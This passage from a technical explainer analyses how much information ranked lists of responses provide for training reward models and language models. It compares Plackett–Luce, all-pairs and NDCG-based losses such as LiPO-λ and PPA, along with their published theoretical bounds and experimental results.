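The precision of the estimate along each gap is $h^2/g = 3K/(4(K+1))$. A random comparison provides $1/(2(K-1))$, so a ranking fitted by the all-pairs loss is worth

$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$$

comparisons. The table is an original calculation from these formulas, not a published result.

| Responses in the list | Pairs on paper | Full ranking | Same ranking, all-pairs loss | Top choice only | Information that the all-pairs loss wastes |
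|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.50 | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.43 | 5.00 | 1.60 | 8% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.78 | 12.5% |

The same ratios hold for a linear reward model, whatever its features, because the features affect every column in the same way.

The information in a full ranking grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, while the number of pairs grows with its square. A ninth response creates eight new pairs but adds only 1.78 comparisons' worth of information. In general, the K-th response adds $2(1 - 1/K)$ comparisons' worth, which is less than two.

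The random-error version of the Plackett–Luce model explains why. Suppose the annotator could report each response's perceived reward, with its single random error, instead of only the order. These K noisy numbers would be as informative as $2(K-1)$ comparisons, or 16 for a list of nine. The order cannot contain more information than the numbers that produced it. The full ranking of nine is equivalent to 12.3 comparisons, so it already captures most of that information.

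The all-pairs loss wastes little of the information in short lists. The waste is between 6% and 12.5% for lists of four to nine responses, the lengths OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and rises to 25% as lists become very long. At nine responses, a developer would need about 14% more rankings to make up the difference. Treating the pairs as independent has a more serious effect on the reported precision, because the true variance of the all-pairs estimate for a list of $K$ responses is $(K+1)/3$ times what the usual formula gives, or 3.3 times for a list of nine.

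Naming only the best response gives less information than two pairwise comparisons, however long the list. The annotator may have read nine responses closely, but the developer learns little about the eight that lost. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) made this point about robots in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. In their system, a person first demonstrates a task by steering the robot. The system then generates two new movements and shows them with the demonstration, or with whichever movement the person preferred last time. Palan and colleagues considered asking only for the best of the three, but they asked for a ranking because the top choice alone would waste information about the other two. If the three movements are equally good, the ranking contains 75% more information than the top choice.

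### When the responses differ in worth

Unequal worths make outcomes easier to predict, so any annotation carries less information. They also spread the information unevenly. The next table gives the results of the same method for A, B and C, with worths 4, 2 and 1, and shows each reward gap separately. The unit is still one comparison of a random pair from the list.

| Reward gap | Full ranking | All-pairs loss | Top choice only |
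|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.54 | 2.52 | 1.81 |
| A and C | 2.41 | 2.30 | 1.26 |
| B and C | 2.33 | 2.16 | 0.91 |
| Any gap, if worths were equal | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 |

When the responses have unequal worths, the full ranking does at least as well relative to random pairs as it does when the worths are equal. Random pairs often match responses of very different worth, whereas a ranking tends to leave responses of similar worth to compete in a later choice. The waste from the all-pairs loss in this case varies from 1% for A and B to 7% for B and C.

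Top-choice feedback changes the most. Its information about the gap between two responses is the information from a direct comparison times the probability that one of the two comes first. That probability is 6/7 for A and B, but only 3/7 for B and C. Asking for the best of three therefore gives less information about B and C than comparing a random pair. Top-choice feedback may suit a developer who only wants to find the best response, but it is a poor way to learn how the weaker responses compare.

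### Published results on list length

Several theoretical papers support linear growth, though they measure it in different ways. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses the fact that pairs with no response in common are independent under Plackett–Luce. For example, a ranking of A, B, C and D gives two independent comparisons, A against B and C against D. A ranking of K responses gives K/2 such comparisons, rounded down. For nine responses that is four, about a third of the 12.3 in the table, but the number still grows in proportion to K.

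Wang and colleagues apply this to an algorithm that must compare the same two items many times. They fill the list with copies of both items, so that one ranking gives K/2 independent comparisons of the two. For short lists, this reduces the number of queries by a factor proportional to K. They warn that the reduction may be an artefact of the model, since a person who ranks several copies of the same two items is unlikely to judge each copy afresh. A similar problem affects the figures in both tables, which assume that an annotator's errors on different responses are independent. An annotator who always favours short answers makes the same error throughout the list, so ranking more responses does not average it out.

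Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, study $m$ annotators who each rank $k$ items from a pool of $n$. When the developer assigns the items at random, the total squared error of the estimated rewards is of order

$$\frac{n^2}{mk},$$

up to a logarithmic factor, and no method of assigning items can do better by more than that factor. The error depends on the product $mk$, the total number of items that annotators read. Doubling the length of every list therefore helps about as much as doubling the number of annotators. The rate is the same for the full-ranking loss, for the all-pairs loss and for disjoint pairs, so it does not distinguish between them. They differ only in the constant.

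Their calculation of the Fisher information at equal worths contains the factor $1 - H_k/k$, which is the full-ranking value above divided by $2k$. To isolate the constant, they also simulated complete rankings of 1,024 items and cut them into shorter lists, keeping the total number of items read the same. With equal worths, the squared error was about four times as large for pairs as for complete rankings. The formula predicts this ratio, because a long ranking provides nearly two comparisons' worth of information per response and a pair provides half of one. When the rewards varied uniformly between −2 and 2, the ratio rose to about six, so long lists gained even more from unequal worths than A, B and C suggest.

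Research on finding the best few items in a large pool shows how rankings and top choices differ. Jang and colleagues showed in 2017 that the required number of full rankings is proportional to $1/K$, where K is the length of the list, according to *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (Nguyen, 2022). For top choices, Nguyen finds that the number is proportional to $1 + 1/(K-1)$. This equals $K/(K-1)$, so it is inversely proportional to the top-choice value in the first table. It falls from 2 for pairs towards 1 as K grows, so even a very long list saves at most half of the annotations.

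The theorem is weaker than this agreement suggests, because it holds only up to an unspecified constant. Since $1 + 1/(K-1)$ lies between 1 and 2, it can't by itself distinguish a modest benefit from none. Nguyen's simulations are more informative. They used 50 items and lists of two, four, six and eight. Longer lists identified the best items more reliably, but each increase in length helped less than the one before.

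Top choices look even weaker in active ranking, where the learner picks each list after seeing the earlier answers. Chen, Li and Mao (2017), in *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking*, calculate how many top-choice queries an algorithm needs to find the best items among $n$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the list length $K$ affects only the term $n/K$, the number of lists needed to show every item once. The other terms depend on how close the items are in worth. Unless nearly all the items are much worse than the best ones, these terms dominate and pairs work about as well as long lists.

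Long lists can be very useful when one response is far better than the rest. Suppose one response has worth 100 and nine others have worth 1. An annotator who sees all ten will pick the best one with probability 100/109, or 92%, so a single answer makes it unlikely that any of the other nine is the best. Finding the best response through pairwise comparisons would take several queries. Samples from one well-trained model are more typically similar in quality, and in that case one answer rules out very little.

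Ren, Liu and Shroff (2018), in *PAC Ranking from Pairwise and Listwise Queries*, consider the harder case, in which no item's worth exceeds another's by more than a fixed factor. In the worst case, the minimum number of queries has the same order for every list length, so longer lists can save at most a constant factor. In their simulations, longer lists still reduced the number of queries needed. The two findings are compatible, because a constant-factor saving, such as halving the number of queries, can still noticeably reduce a developer's costs.

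These limits on active ranking apply to top-choice feedback. They are not evidence against collecting full rankings.

### Why some guarantees worsened with length

A developer who wants a good policy needs more than precise reward gaps. Wang and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs fewer queries to find a near-optimal policy when it can ask for longer rankings. Other guarantees weaken as the list length K grows. The bound by Zhu and colleagues for the full-ranking loss grows with K². *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) lists two later bounds, by Mukherjee and colleagues and by Thekumparampil and colleagues, that grow with K³. Taken literally, K³ growth would make a list of nine about 90 times worse than a pair.

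Bounds that worsen with K understate what a ranking offers, because a learner could pick two responses from each list at random, ignore the others, and keep the guarantee for pairs. The worsening must come from the proofs or from a poor use of the data.

A choice among many responses contains little information about any particular pair. With K equally good responses, the first choice gives each pair a weight of only 1/K² in the Fisher information. A proof that relies on this small weight but still allows for the noise of the whole ranking gives a much weaker bound. Hajek and colleagues avoid the problem by counting how many successive choices include both members of a pair. When the responses are equally good, the average is $(K+1)/3$, or about 3.3 in a list of nine. The later choices also have fewer competitors, so each gives more information about the pair.

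### M-AUPO and its guarantee

Lee and colleagues present their guarantee as the first in which the suboptimality gap shrinks as lists become longer. Wang and colleagues had already proved a saving in queries, but they filled their lists with copies of two items, while Lee and colleagues use distinct responses. In Lee and colleagues' setting, a random prompt arrives in each round. The learner picks two to $K$ of the $N$ candidate responses, and an annotator ranks them according to the Plackett–Luce model. The reward is linear in $d$ features. After $T$ rounds, the learner outputs a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt.

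Their algorithm is called M-AUPO, short for Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization. It maintains a matrix $\Lambda_t$, which adds up the curvature from all previous rounds and so records how much the learner already knows in each direction. For a list $S$, the all-pairs version of the algorithm calculates

$$f_t(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\{a,b\}\subset S} q_{ab}(1-q_{ab})\,\big\|\phi(x_t,a) - \phi(x_t,b)\big\|^2_{\Lambda_t^{-1}},$$

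where $q_{ab}$ is the current estimate of the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$. The squared norm measures the uncertainty about their reward gap. The factor $q_{ab}(1-q_{ab})$ is largest when the outcome is hard to predict. A pair therefore scores highly if the learner knows little about the gap and the annotator could plausibly prefer either response.

Finding the list with the highest score is computationally hard in general, so M-AUPO builds a list step by step. It starts with the highest-scoring pair. It then keeps adding the response that raises $f_t$ the most until the list has K responses or every remaining candidate would lower the score.

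Dividing by $|S|$ rarely penalises long lists. If the estimated rewards are all equal, $f_t$ is a quarter of the total squared distance between the responses' features and their average. Adding a response can never reduce this total, so M-AUPO always fills the list up to K. It stops early only when the estimated rewards differ greatly, because a response that would almost certainly lose to every other response in the list adds almost nothing to the sum but still increases $|S|$.

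The version for the full-ranking loss applies the same idea to each successive choice. It must average over the rankings the annotator might give, which requires an approximation. Both versions update the weights after each round without refitting the earlier data. The full-ranking version makes one small update for each of the K positions, and the all-pairs version makes one for each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs.

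With high probability, the suboptimality gap after $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|S_t|}},$$

apart from logarithms and a second term that shrinks faster with $T$. If every list has K responses, this becomes $d/\sqrt{TK}$. Going from pairs to lists of eight would halve the bound, as would collecting four times as many pairs. As in Hajek and colleagues' result, the bound depends on the total number of responses that the annotators rank, here $TK$.

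The proof shows where the benefit comes from. Let $u_t$ be the learner's uncertainty about the reward gap between the best response to prompt $x_t$ and the one that the final policy picks. The policy's loss on that prompt is at most $u_t$ times the error in the weights, which is of order $\sqrt{d}$. Because M-AUPO starts from the highest-scoring pair and never lets the score fall, its list scores at least as highly as this pair. A ranking of the list then reduces the learner's uncertainty by an amount proportional to $|S_t|$ times the score. The total reduction over all rounds can't exceed order $d$, so the sum of $|S_t|u_t^2$ can't either. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss is therefore at most

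$$\frac{\sqrt d}{T}\sum_t u_t \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt d}{T}\sqrt{\sum_t \frac{1}{|S_t|}}\,\sqrt{\sum_t |S_t|\,u_t^2} \;\le\; \frac{d}{T}\sqrt{\sum_t \frac{1}{|S_t|}}.$$

In other words, the learner has a fixed amount of uncertainty to remove, and longer lists remove it in fewer rounds.

Lee and colleagues also improve on how earlier bounds treat large rewards. Those bounds contain a factor $e^B$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of the weight vector. Lee and colleagues remove this factor from the main term by analysing the early rounds, in which the learner is very uncertain, separately from the rest. In the later rounds, the final policy's response is within one unit of reward of the best one, and a comparison between two responses that close is always reasonably informative.

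The factor still appears in the second term, which is $d^2K^4e^{6B}/T$ for the full-ranking loss and $d^2e^{6B}/T$ for the all-pairs loss. Both can be very large. With five features, lists of five and $B = 1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term exceeds the second only after about 20 million rounds with the all-pairs loss and about eight trillion with the full-ranking loss. The theorem for the all-pairs loss also requires lists that are short relative to the number of features, which is a mild condition for language models.

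The second terms of the two bounds favour the all-pairs loss, but the difference may only reflect a less careful proof for the full-ranking loss, much like Zhu and colleagues' extra factor of K². Lee and colleagues interpret their result as explaining why breaking rankings into pairs has worked well in practice. The result shows that the all-pairs loss keeps the benefit of longer lists, but because it is an upper bound, it cannot show that this loss is better than the full-ranking loss.

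### How fast the gap can shrink

Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a suboptimality gap below order $d/(K\sqrt{T})$. They describe this as matching their upper bound when every list has K responses, but the two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, which is 3 for lists of nine. It is therefore still unknown whether making lists four times as long can reduce the gap to a quarter or only to a half.

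The information calculation favours a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $1/K$. The standard error of an estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the information, so a rate of $1/K$ would require the information in a ranking to grow with $K^2$, as if every pair were an independent comparison. Even if an annotator reported the perceived reward of each response, the information would grow only with $K$. This is not a proof, because the suboptimality gap depends on which response the policy picks as well as on the error in the rewards. But it suggests that the upper bound has the right dependence on $K$ and that a sharper argument could raise the lower bound.

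### The experiments

Lee and colleagues first tested M-AUPO on synthetic data with five features, 100 prompts and 100 candidate responses. They ran 200 rounds, repeated each run 20 times, and set the maximum list length to 2, 3, 5, 7 or 10. The suboptimality gap fell as lists became longer, whichever loss they used. 200 rounds is far too few for the theorem's main term to dominate, so the experiments are separate evidence that longer lists help, but they don't confirm the predicted rate.

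They also compared M-AUPO with three other ways of selecting responses. *Uniform* takes K random responses. *Best&Ref* takes only two, the response with the highest estimated reward and a random one. *DopeWolfe*, the method of Thekumparampil and colleagues, chooses K responses but learns about each prompt separately. The table gives the suboptimality gap after 200 rounds with K = 5.

| Selection method | Full-ranking loss | All-pairs loss |
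|---|---|---|
| DopeWolfe | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Best&Ref | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Random lists of five beat the pairs of Best&Ref by a wide margin, and choosing the five responses carefully reduced the gap further. DopeWolfe's poor result shows that long lists are of little use if the learner can't apply what it learns on one prompt to others.

The second set of experiments used 5,000 prompts from each of two real datasets, TREC-DL (100 candidate answers per question) and NECTAR (seven). A small language model, Gemma 2B, supplied 2,048 features for each answer. A reward model based on Mistral-7B served as the true reward, which the simulated annotator used to rank answers. Over 20,000 rounds, longer lists again gave smaller gaps on both datasets. With lists of three, M-AUPO finished with a rescaled gap of 0.22 on TREC-DL and 0.17 on NECTAR, compared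 with 0.29 and 0.21 for random lists.

These experiments used real prompts and answers, but no person ranked them, so the experiments could not show whether people become less careful as lists grow. The policy also chose from a fixed set of answers, which is simpler than training a language model to write better ones. Lee and colleagues ran only the all-pairs version on the real datasets, because it needed less computation and had done better on the synthetic data.

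### Why the all-pairs loss did better

The advantage of the all-pairs loss seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' theorem that, with enough data, the full-ranking estimate is at least as precise as the all-pairs estimate in every direction. The synthetic annotators followed the Plackett–Luce model, so a wrong model of the rankings can't explain the discrepancy.

Lee and colleagues attribute the result to the selection rule, whose full-ranking version must approximate an average over possible rankings, while the all-pairs version calculates its score exactly. This could explain the difference for M-AUPO, but not for the other methods, which do not use that rule and still did slightly better with the all-pairs loss. Best&Ref always ranks just two responses, for which the losses are identical, yet its gap was 0.14 under one heading and 0.13 under the other. Differences of 0.01 can therefore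 arise from chance, rounding or details of the implementation, and only M-AUPO's difference, 0.02, is larger.

The theorem also predicts only a small advantage for the full-ranking loss. With five equally good responses, the all-pairs loss fails to use 8% of the information, which increases the standard error by about 4%. An effect this small would be hard to detect in 20 runs, and a minor practical problem with the full-ranking loss could easily outweigh it.

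Such a problem has at least two possible causes. Zhu and colleagues' theorem compares two estimates fitted fully to the same rankings, whereas M-AUPO makes one pass through the data and each version selects its own lists, so the two learn from different rankings. The updates also include a penalty that restrains the weights while data are scarce. For lists of five equally good responses, the all-pairs loss has 1.84 times the curvature of the full-ranking loss because it counts overlapping evidence several times. If both versions use the same penalty, it restrains the all-pairs version less. The all-pairs version's overconfidence would then act as a higher learning rate, which may well help in a run of only 200 rounds.

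Lee and colleagues' comparison does not separate these explanations. A cleaner test would fit both losses to convergence on the same lists and tune the penalty for each. Zhu and colleagues came closer to this in a simulation where they fitted both estimates to the same rankings, and the full-ranking loss did better.

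## Loss functions that use the whole order

Developers have also trained language models directly on rankings with losses other than the two that Lee and colleagues compared. Several come from learning to rank, the branch of information retrieval that trains search engines to sort documents for a query. The losses differ in which ordering mistakes they penalise most and in whether they use the scores behind a ranking or only the order.

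All of them act on implicit rewards $s_1, \dots, s_K$, numbered in the annotator's order from best to worst. They are easiest to compare through the *push* on each response, $g_k = -\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial s_k$. A gradient step moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x),$$

so a positive push tends to raise a response's probability and a negative push tends to lower it. If a loss depends only on differences between rewards, its pushes on a list sum to zero.

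### The full-ranking loss in DPO

With implicit rewards in the full-ranking loss, the push on the response in position $k$ is

$$g_k = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j \ge i} e^{s_j}}.$$

The 1 stands for the one choice in which the response is picked. The sum subtracts the model's probability of picking that response at every choice where it was available. The worst response is available at every choice and is picked only at the last, when nothing else is left, so its sum has the most terms.

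At the first training step, the model equals the reference model and every implicit reward is zero, so a choice among $m$ responses deducts $1/m$ from the push on each. For a list of four, the pushes from first to last are 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. For a list of eight, the loss raises the top five responses and lowers the bottom three, and its push on the last (−1.72) is about twice as strong as its push on the first (0.88).

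### All-pairs losses, RRHF and PRO

The all-pairs loss pushes the two members of each pair apart with equal force:

$$g_k = \sum_{j > k} \sigma(s_j - s_k) - \sum_{j < k} \sigma(s_k - s_j).$$

Each pair raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the model's current probability of getting the pair wrong. At the first step this probability is ½ for every pair, so the net changes for four responses, from best to worst, are proportional to 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. At this step, the change for each response depends only on how many others it beat.

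A variant replaces the logistic function with a hinge, $\max(0,\, 1 - (s_i - s_j))$, for each pair in which response $i$ ranks above response $j$. The gradient with respect to the reward gap is constant until the gap reaches 1 and zero after that. With β = 0.05, a gap of 1 means that the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times the ratio under the reference model.

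RRHF and PRO (Preference Ranking Optimization), both from 2023 and now mainly of historical interest, are easy to confuse. RRHF, by Yuan and colleagues, sums a hinge loss over every pair in the list. It has no margin or reference model, and its reward is the average log-probability per token. PRO, by Song and colleagues, has one term for each successive choice, as in Plackett–Luce, though it is sometimes grouped with all-pairs losses. Liu and colleagues therefore treat PRO and full-ranking DPO as the same loss, but the two use different rewards, since PRO, like RRHF, uses average log-probability. Both RRHF and PRO add a term that trains the model to imitate the best response.

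### Losses built on a ranking metric

Search engineers usually judge a sorted list by its *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), a score that rewards placing good items near the top. Each response has a quality label $\psi$ between 0 and 1. If the model places response $j$ in position $\tau(j)$, then

$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{2^{\psi_j} - 1}{\log_2(1 + \tau(j))},$$

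where $N$ is the value of the sum for the correct order, so a perfect list scores 1. The numerator is the response's *gain*. The denominator discounts lower positions: the first four positions count for 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43.

Suitable labels for the responses A, B and C are their average probabilities of winning, counting a half for each response against itself. These are 0.656, 0.5 and 0.344. Swapping B and C lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.98, swapping A and B lowers it to 0.94, and swapping A and C lowers it to 0.84. The labels of A and B are as far apart as those of B and C, but the mistake at the top of the list lowers NDCG three times as much.

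NDCG changes only when two responses change places, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and it cannot serve directly as a loss. LiPO-λ, the method that Liu and colleagues recommend, uses it to weight the all-pairs loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = -\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau(i))} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau(j))}\right|.$$

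Apart from the constant $N$, the weight $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in NDCG from swapping responses $i$ and $j$ in the model's current order. The weight is largest when their labels are far apart and the model ranks one of the two near the top.

The labels contain information that the order does not. Liu and colleagues compare a list labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 with one labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The full-ranking and all-pairs losses treat the two lists the same. When the responses hold the same positions in both lists, LiPO-λ gives the pair of top and bottom responses about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second.

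Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA) makes NDCG itself smooth. It first appeared under another name in *Ordinal Preference Optimization* by Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024). Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, renamed it and added theory, a larger model and a human evaluation. PPA replaces the hard sort with a matrix $\hat P$ whose entry $\hat P_{ij}$ is roughly the probability that response $j$ belongs in position $i$:

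$$\hat P_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{(K + 1 - 2i)\,s_j - \sum_m |s_j - s_m|}{T}\right).$$

Each row of $\hat P$ sums to one. Sinkhorn scaling then alternately rescales the rows and columns until the columns also sum to one, so that no response counts more than once. The loss is the negative of the resulting NDCG, with $\sum_j \hat P_{ij}(2^{\psi_j}-1)$ as the gain in position $i$. The temperature $T$ controls how closely the result matches an exact sort. For the scores 9, 1, 5 and 2, $T = 0.1$ reproduces the sorted list 9, 5, 2, 1, while $T = 10$ gives 6.7, 4.8, 3.2 and 2.3.

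Two related methods smooth NDCG in different ways. ApproxNDCG replaces the position of each response $j$ with $1 + \sum_{i \ne j} \sigma(\alpha(s_i - s_j))$, where the sum is a soft count of the responses above $j$. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) builds a differentiable NDCG from permutation matrices and combines it with a new way of scoring responses.

### The first training step compared

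The table gives the pushes on a list of four responses at the first step, when all implicit rewards are zero. The labels are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, following Liu and colleagues' rule for when only the order is known. For LiPO-λ, the model's positions are undefined because all four responses tie, so the table shows several ways of breaking the tie. The figures are original calculations from the formulas, using base-2 logarithms and $T = 1$.

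| Loss | Pushes on ranks 1 to 4 | Same, with upward pushes scaled to total 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 0.75, 0.42, −0.08, −1.08 | 0.64, 0.36, −0.07, −0.93 |
| All pairs | 1.50, 0.50, −0.50, −1.50 | 0.75, 0.25, −0.25, −0.75 |
| LiPO-λ, ties in the annotator's order | 0.40, 0.01, −0.14, −0.26 | 0.98, 0.02, −0.35, −0.65 |
| LiPO-λ, ties in the reverse order | 0.28, 0.12, −0.03, −0.36 | 0.70, 0.30, −0.08, −0.92 |
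| LiPO-λ, average over random ties | 0.24, 0.06, −0.09, −0.21 | 0.80, 0.20, −0.29, −0.71 |
| PPA | 0.13, 0.03, −0.05, −0.12 | 0.80, 0.20, −0.29, −0.71 |

The last column is the more useful one, because the optimisers in these experiments largely cancel differences in overall scale. The full-ranking loss mostly pushes down the worst response, while the all-pairs loss treats the top and bottom symmetrically. LiPO-λ puts almost all its upward push on the best response if the model already has the right order, but behaves much like the full-ranking loss if the model has the order backwards.

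PPA and the average for LiPO-λ have exactly the same shape. When all rewards are equal, both push each response in proportion to its gain minus the average gain of the list. For PPA,

$$g_k = \frac{G_k - \bar G}{K\,T\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{K+1-2i}{\log_2(1+i)}, \qquad G_k = 2^{\psi_k} - 1.$$

At this point, the discount on lower positions changes the size of the update but not how PPA divides it among the responses. Position starts to affect this division when the implicit rewards are large enough for the soft sort to separate the responses. With β = 0.1, a response that has become ten times as probable as under the reference model has an implicit reward of only 0.23, so a temperature of 1 keeps the sort soft early in training.

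The first step is a poor guide to training as a whole. Liu and colleagues also test a softmax loss, which compares the labels, rescaled to sum to one, with the model's probabilities of choosing each response first. With the labels above, its first pushes have exactly the same shape as those of the all-pairs loss, but it did far worse in their experiments.

### Reward gaps or only the order

If rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, both the full-ranking and all-pairs losses recover the true reward gaps that DPO relies on. The metric-based losses do not, because any rewards in the right order give an NDCG of 1, whatever the gaps. With these losses, β therefore no longer sets the balance between reward and divergence from the reference model in the way the DPO derivation describes.

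LiPO-λ can also distort the odds when its labels come from the annotator's own ranking. The weight on a pair then depends on the ranking, since A and C are two ranks apart in the order A, B, C but adjacent in A, C, B. With labels for three ranks and the 105 rankings of A, B and C used earlier, the weighted odds are 2.16 for A over B, 2.08 for B over C and 4.67 for A over C, compared with true odds of 2, 2 and 4. This bias is much smaller than for best–worst pairs, and it disappears if each response keeps the same label in every ranking.

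Zhao and colleagues argue that a correct order is the better aim. They point out that the average all-pairs loss can be below its starting value of log 2 (0.693) while the order is still wrong. For example, rewards of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 for the best, second and third responses give a loss of 0.662. However, a smooth NDCG can also improve on its starting value while two responses remain out of order.

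Their second argument concerns *rank flips*, in which training corrects a pair that the reference model had the wrong way round. They claim that NDCG training flips more pairs than DPO, but this does not follow from their assumptions. They model the change in a pair's log probability ratio as a normal variable, and assume that NDCG training gives it a smaller mean and a smaller spread than DPO, with a ratio of mean to spread at least as high. Suppose the reference model's log ratios have a standard deviation of 1. If the change under NDCG training has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, it corrects about 9% of the wrong pairs, because even a consistent change of that size is too small to reverse most mistakes. A DPO change with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has the same ratio of mean to spread but corrects about 58%. Zhao and colleagues did count more flips for PPA than for DPO or LiPO-λ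 in training, but their theorem does not explain this result.

### The LiPO experiments

Liu and colleagues published LiPO at NAACL 2025, but the experiments date from 2024 and use T5, an older family of language models. They first fine-tuned T5-large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts (TL;DR) and to give helpful answers in dialogue (AnthropicHH). An 11-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human comparisons, supplied the labels. Every loss used the same eight responses per prompt and β = 0.05. The table gives win rates in per cent against the fine-tuning target texts, as judged by the reward model and by a separate model, PaLM 2.

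| Loss | TL;DR, labelling model | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | HH, labelling model | HH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| All pairs, hinge | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| All pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Full ranking | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

LiPO-λ comes first in every column. Evaluation by the labelling model is biased, because that model also supplied the labels and was used to select the checkpoint from each run. PaLM 2 was used for neither. Under PaLM 2, LiPO-λ leads clearly on dialogue, but on summaries its lead is about one point and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The full-ranking and all-pairs losses score nearly the same throughout. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ still led the all-pairs loss by 1.0 to 1.4 points under PaLM 2.

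The human evaluation is better evidence. For each task, three crowd workers saw three anonymous responses in random order and chose the best. On summaries, they chose the response from the model trained with LiPO-λ 40% of the time, the all-pairs loss 19% and the full-ranking loss 16%, and the rest were ties. On dialogue, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%.

An ablation supports using both factors in the weighting. Setting either the label factor or the position factor to a constant gave worse results on both tasks. Most losses gave better results with lists of more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving consistently as lists grew.

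Liu and colleagues also tested whether the method works with human rankings and no scores. They used about 2,600 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, each with three ranked responses. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the win rate was 27.1% for LiPO-λ, 25.5% for the all-pairs loss and 23.5% for the full-ranking loss. The validation set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over the all-pairs loss is two or three prompts.

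### The PPA experiments

Zhao and colleagues worked with more recent models and compared more losses. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they combined four responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with five from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. They scored all nine with the reward model ArmoRM and kept the two best, the two worst and four of the remaining five, which gives lists of eight.

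Their pairwise baselines use the same lists. *Single pair* uses only the best and worst responses. *Best against the rest* pairs the best response with each of the others and averages the loss, which equals the expected loss from pairing it with one of the others at random. The third baseline uses all pairs. The table shows win rates in per cent for Mistral-7B against its fine-tuned starting point. The judges are a pairwise preference model, ArmoRM, and GPT-4 Turbo on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The last column is the average response length on AlpacaEval.

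| Loss | Preference model | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pair | 71.9 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 52.2 | 877 |
| Best against the rest | 84.4 | 82.4 | 86.7 | 63.4 | 1,096 |
| All pairs | 85.3 | 83.3 | 82.8 | 61.6 | 1,054 |
| All pairs, hinge | 84.1 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 66.3 | 1,023 |
| Full ranking | 83.8 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 66.6 | 1,041 |
| LiPO-λ | 85.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 69.1 | 1,140 |
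| ApproxNDCG | 82.0 | 74.6 | 85.8 | 67.5 | 1,284 |
| PPA | 85.0 | 83.1 | 87.5 | 67.8 | 1,120 |

PPA has the highest average over the four judges, 80.85, but LiPO-λ is only 0.14 behind. PPA leads only on AlpacaEval. All pairs does better than PPA according to the preference model, the full-ranking loss does better according to ArmoRM, and LiPO-λ does better on MT-Bench.

AlpacaEval win rates also tend to rise with response length. The four losses that produce the longest responses have the four highest win rates, between 85.8% and 87.5%. The next three produce shorter responses and are all close to 83%, while single pair has the shortest responses and the lowest win rate. Language-model judges are known to favour longer answers, so part of PPA's lead on this benchmark may be due to length.

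On Qwen2-0.5B, a much smaller model, PPA led on three of the four measures. It beat the all-pairs loss by 0.4 points under the preference model, 0.8 under ArmoRM and 4.4 on AlpacaEval. On Llama 3.1-8B, PPA beat the next best loss by about one point or less on three measures, but the all-pairs loss won on the fourth, the Arena-Hard benchmark, by 61.6% to 60.2%.

Despite its earlier success, LiPO-λ did worse than both the all-pairs and full-ranking losses on Qwen2-0.5B and Llama 3.1-8B when scored with the preference model and ArmoRM. Its advantage may therefore depend on the models, the labels or how carefully the experimenters tune it.

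Twenty people compared 300 pairs of outputs across three match-ups. They preferred PPA to the fine-tuned starting model in 68% of cases, to DPO in 55% and to LiPO-λ in 54%. With about 100 pairs per match-up, the margin of error is roughly ten points, so only the first result clearly differs from an even split.

### Whether the comparisons isolate the loss

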